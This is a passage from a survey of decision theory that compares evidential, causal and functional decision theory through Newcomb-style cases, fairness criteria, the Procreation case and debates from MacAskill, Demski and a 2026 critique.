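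1. EDT condemns taking one box. The predictor then fills the box for people who take one, so taking one is excellent news and EDT recommends it.
2. EDT condemns taking both. The predictor then fills the box for people who take both, so EDT recommends taking both.
3. EDT condemns neither. The box is then always empty, so taking both is worth $1,000 more and EDT condemns taking one.

A predictor can't announce a reward for choosing irrationally by the standards of Eve, the evidential agent, because the announcement would make that choice rational for her. It can do so with Carl, the causal agent, because a reward that is already in the box gives him no reason to change his choice. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently think that two-boxers' poverty proves a lot, while two-boxers can consistently deny that it proves anything.

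Fiona is safe for the same reason whenever the forecast depends on her decision function. If the predictor promises $1,000,000 for an output that FDT would otherwise reject, choosing that output earns the money, so FDT recommends it.

### Equal opportunities

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells develops Lewis's reply with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only that box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue usually makes $1,000,000 and Green usually makes $1,000, even though Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time and Green takes all the money available. Wells thinks that if Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains and fills the box for those with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, then one-boxers get rich because, like Blue, they have better opportunities.

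Fiona would reject the comparison. She takes both boxes in Bluecomb, as she does whenever a predictor bases its prediction on eye colour, but takes only one if the brain scan reveals how she decides.

Wells still thinks average wealth is a good guide to rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, and he offers a case in which this counts against EDT. A fair coin toss has determined whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. An agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while people who pay lose $2,000, and the obvious explanation is that paying is foolish.

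Wells then adds a predictor, who forecast whether the agent would pay for the box and set a light accordingly:

| | Forecast: she pays | Forecast: she takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | On or off, by coin toss | On |
| Box contains the invoice | Off | On or off, by coin toss |

The agent may look at the light before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking. Suppose the predictor is perfect and Eve looks. If the light is on, her options are worth:

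- Pay for the box: 6,000 − 3,000 = $3,000, since it must contain the cheque
- Take it for free: 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 ≈ $2,667

If the light is off, they are worth:

- Pay for the box: 1/3 × 6,000 − 2/3 × 4,000 − 3,000 ≈ −$3,667
- Take it for free: −$4,000, since it must contain the invoice

Eve foresees that if she looks at the light, she will pay for the box whatever it shows and lose $2,000 on average. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. Carl looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Fiona does the same, because her function's output doesn't affect the coin flip that determined the box's contents.

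Eve can't blame her losses on worse opportunities, since everyone has an even chance of a cheque. Her defenders could point out that, among people who have seen the light on, those who pay for the box do better. But she paid the author of the termite letter because of the same kind of comparison, and if she relies on it here, she can hardly use Carl's average wealth in Newcomb's problem against him.

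Both sides of the dispute over Newcomb's problem could agree that a comparison is fair if the agents differ only in what they decide and in what their decisions make a difference to. But they disagree about whether that includes the contents of the opaque box. Carl considers the contents an unfair advantage, while Eve and Fiona consider them part of the difference their decisions make. The test can't settle the dispute, because applying it requires already knowing who is right.

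*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the appeal to opportunities more directly. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to force an agent's choice but never has to, because the agent makes that choice on her own. Advocates of such cases typically claim that she has no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who grants this cannot also excuse poor two-boxers by saying they never had an opportunity to make more.

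In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a two-boxer comes to think that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, rather than how much they have. For example, an heiress who squanders half her fortune may still be richer than a careful saver.

### Testing acts or testing theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) proposes judging decision theories by their results. The approach comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought that the best rule for succeeding at a task is rational, whatever its justification. Suppose two people in separate rooms each win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either side, and players who choose at random win half the time. In practice, most people say "heads", so they win more than half the time.

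Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who varies the treatment, controls everything else and records what happens to the disease. In a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, the theorist must first decide what to vary:

- If she varies the act and holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, two-boxers make $1,000 more, whether or not the boxes are transparent.
- If she varies the act and lets the forecast vary with it, one-boxers do better with an opaque box. With transparent boxes, the contents are already known, and two-boxers do better.
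- If she varies the theory that agents follow, theories that recommend one box do better in both versions.

These three experiments match the advice of CDT, EDT and FDT. Greene defends the third, and calls the theories it favours *success-first* theories. Gauthier's and Meacham's theories are earlier examples. EDT is not a success-first theory, because its followers stop getting rich once they can see into the boxes. In Greene's view, a causal theorist could also run the third experiment, since it measures the effects of *following a theory*.

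But the result depends on when the experimenter assigns the theories. If she assigns them before the predictor studies the agents, one-boxers get rich. If she assigns them after he has filled the boxes, people who receive CDT make $1,000 more than people who receive FDT. Greene assumes that the predictor forecasts each type of agent accurately, so the experimenter must assign the theories before he studies the agents. A two-boxer can accept Greene's account of the result and still ask why an experiment on theories should determine which *act* is rational.

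### Fair problems

No decision theory can do best in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They therefore claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in what they informally call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They add that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

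They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards any agent who predictably takes one box, regardless of how or why she does it. They contrast it with a problem designed to reward followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which always chooses the act that comes first in the alphabet. In that problem, the predictor rewards agents for the way they decide. Their definition of fairness also excludes predictors who reward people for what they would do in a different problem, such as the demon in Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge.

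Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of a fair problem isn't precise. Suppose a copy of Fiona is in the next room, and a player wins $100 for pressing a different button from the copy. Fiona always loses, while Carl or Eve might win. The payoff depends only on which button the player presses, so the game seems to meet the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that the right comparison is with Carl playing against a copy of himself. But they don't know a general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

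Daniel Hintze's 2014 thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, compares decision theories over a class of problems. One decision procedure dominates another if it performs well on every problem in the class where the other does, and also on some where the other performs badly. Performing well means having a higher expected utility before the problem begins. Hintze argued that timeless and updateless decision theory, two forerunners of FDT, dominate CDT and EDT in this sense.

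FDT likewise dominates both rivals in average payoff over the eleven problems in the table. This claim doesn't require FDT to win in every possible world. But the comparison still requires choosing a class of problems, and a causal theorist has no reason to measure success from before the problem begins when the agent must act partway through it.

In his referee report, Schwarz questions what "depends only on" means in the definition of a fair problem. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a third reading, "tailored to FDT", on which FDT agents achieve more in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems.

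On that third reading, the claim is nearly true by definition. If an agent's payoff depends only on what her decision function returns, FDT tells her to return whatever brings the highest payoff, so no other output could earn her more. CDT comes out best just as easily if acts are judged by how much good they cause, and EDT does if they are judged by how good the news of them would be. It is less trivial that so many well-known problems fit the reading that favours FDT, including several that philosophers devised long before the theory existed.

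### A life made worse by FDT

Schwarz's Procreation case also seems to show FDT making people's lives worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Schwarz gives no figures, so suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to the man, a miserable one is worth 60, and not existing is worth 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended staying childless, there would be a 50% chance that his father had never had him. If the man follows FDT, he compares:

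- Have children: 60
- Stay childless: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

So he has children and is miserable. A causal theorist with the same father knows that his own existence is already settled, so he stays childless and gets 100.

One commenter on Schwarz's post objects that the story is inconsistent. The father must have had the same worry about his own father, and so on back to the first ancestor. That ancestor had no such worry, so he had no reason to make himself miserable by having a child, and there would have been no descendants. Schwarz replies that he meant all his cases to allow for errors. For example, the first ancestor might have had a child by accident, in which case a causal theorist could outperform a functional one.

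A functional theorist could also object to giving the causal theorist a father who followed FDT. If each man's father shared his theory, the causal theorist's father would usually have stayed childless. With the same 50% chance of not being born, the causal theorist gets 50 on average, and the functional theorist gets 60. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested this kind of translation for the game against Fiona's copy.

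But the average of 50 includes people who never exist. Among people who do exist, causal theorists get 100 and functional theorists get 60. In Parfit's desert, the people the driver abandons exist and lose their lives, so it is natural to include them in CDT's average. It is much less clear that someone who was never born has lost anything. Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

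The case also shows that FDT can differ from the rule an engineer would choose for an agent. An engineer designing this man would know that his father had already had him, and would give him CDT. Under FDT, he must consider what would follow if FDT *in general* recommended staying childless, including the effects on people who lived before him.

### Acts, agents and procedures

In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn defends FDT against several of these criticisms, including Procreation, and insists that decision theory is about what kind of agent to be. MacAskill thinks this conflates different questions. One can evaluate a single act, a person's character, or the procedure she uses to make decisions, and the best procedure may sometimes produce a wrong act. In chess, a player wins by checkmating the king, but she can't work out how to open the game from that standard alone, and will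 do better with rules of thumb, such as not moving her queen out too early.

MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures of success in their paper. They sometimes discuss how well FDT agents do in life and sometimes what they would earn from facing one problem repeatedly. At one point they defend Fiona's choice by pointing to how she would do in other possible worlds. On the most common reading, he thinks, they are asking which procedure would earn an agent the most over her lifetime. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so on this reading FDT isn't competing with them.

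Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone should be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They add that it would be strange if the correct theory were one that parents had to hide from their children. MacAskill replies that the best theory for a daughter depends on the world she lives in. If long-dead predictors had filled her boxes and he knew what was inside, he would want her to follow CDT and take both boxes. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. He also thinks the best procedure for a human would be a set of rough rules, because nobody could carry out the calculations these theories require.

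As an alternative, MacAskill suggests *Global CDT*, which applies causal expected utility separately to acts, characters and anything else one might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. This can happen if other people can tell what sort of person the agent is, or if the agent will face similar choices again. He says much the same about the blackmail and hitchhiker cases.

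Global CDT preserves much of what attracts people to FDT, but the two theories still disagree in substance. If twins play once, in secret, and nothing else depends on their characters, being a cooperator causes no benefit. Global CDT then gives no reason to be one, while FDT still recommends cooperating. Some people will also be disappointed that, under global CDT, a good character can lead to irrational acts.

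In a reply to MacAskill, Demski proposes a more exact measure of success than the FDT paper does. He would judge each policy by its expected utility under the *prior*, the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objects that an agent whose prior favours avocado sandwiches would then have to choose avocado even after learning that she prefers hummus.

This objection fails to distinguish an act from a policy. Suppose she is initially 60% confident that she prefers avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other 6. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. Tasting both and choosing the one she prefers is worth 10. As Demski points out, the policy of using what she learns is better even by her prior.

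However, the measure still favours taking Left in Bomb. Demski says his measure is clear for single-player problems. It is less clear when there are several players or when the agent is uncertain about mathematical facts, and the FDT paper concentrates on problems of the second kind.

### The argument resumes in 2026

In June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reopened the dispute with four objections to the claim that FDT gets its followers more utility.

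The post first argues that agents can't gain anything by following FDT, because FDT makes no recommendations without an account of dependence. This is a serious problem for FDT when the predictor only partly resembles the agent. But the post makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match, so the objection doesn't apply to the case of a perfect twin.

Second, it gives examples in which FDT's followers do worse. Academic philosophers might think them silly, or a government might torture them. A predictor might also give $1,000,000 only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The first two examples could be turned against any theory, so Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to fair problems. The third is more interesting because this predictor, like Newcomb's, rewards a choice regardless of which theory produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude this example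 only by saying that the predictor rewards behaviour in a different problem. The author replies that every theory does best when its own followers decide which rewards count.

The third objection is that EDT agents end up better off than other people in the smoking lesion problem, because they are less likely to smoke and so have better health on average. This seems mistaken. Suppose there are 1,000 followers of EDT and 1,000 followers of FDT, with the lesion in half of each group. All of the FDT followers smoke and none of the EDT followers do, but about 500 people in each group get cancer. The smokers are each $1,000 better off. EDT's followers would be healthier only if people with the lesion were less likely to follow EDT, and nothing in the problem suggests that.

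Finally, the post accuses functional theorists of assuming that a beneficial disposition must be rational. Like MacAskill, its author judges acts and dispositions separately. The post adds that people who only want to know how to program an AI shouldn't present their answer as a better decision theory.

Two attempts to restate the ideas behind FDT appeared within the next ten days. Pragmatic FDT addresses the first objection on this list by requiring a match that the agent can find and test. Schmied accepts the fourth objection and recommends acting as FDT says, but no longer calls those acts rational.
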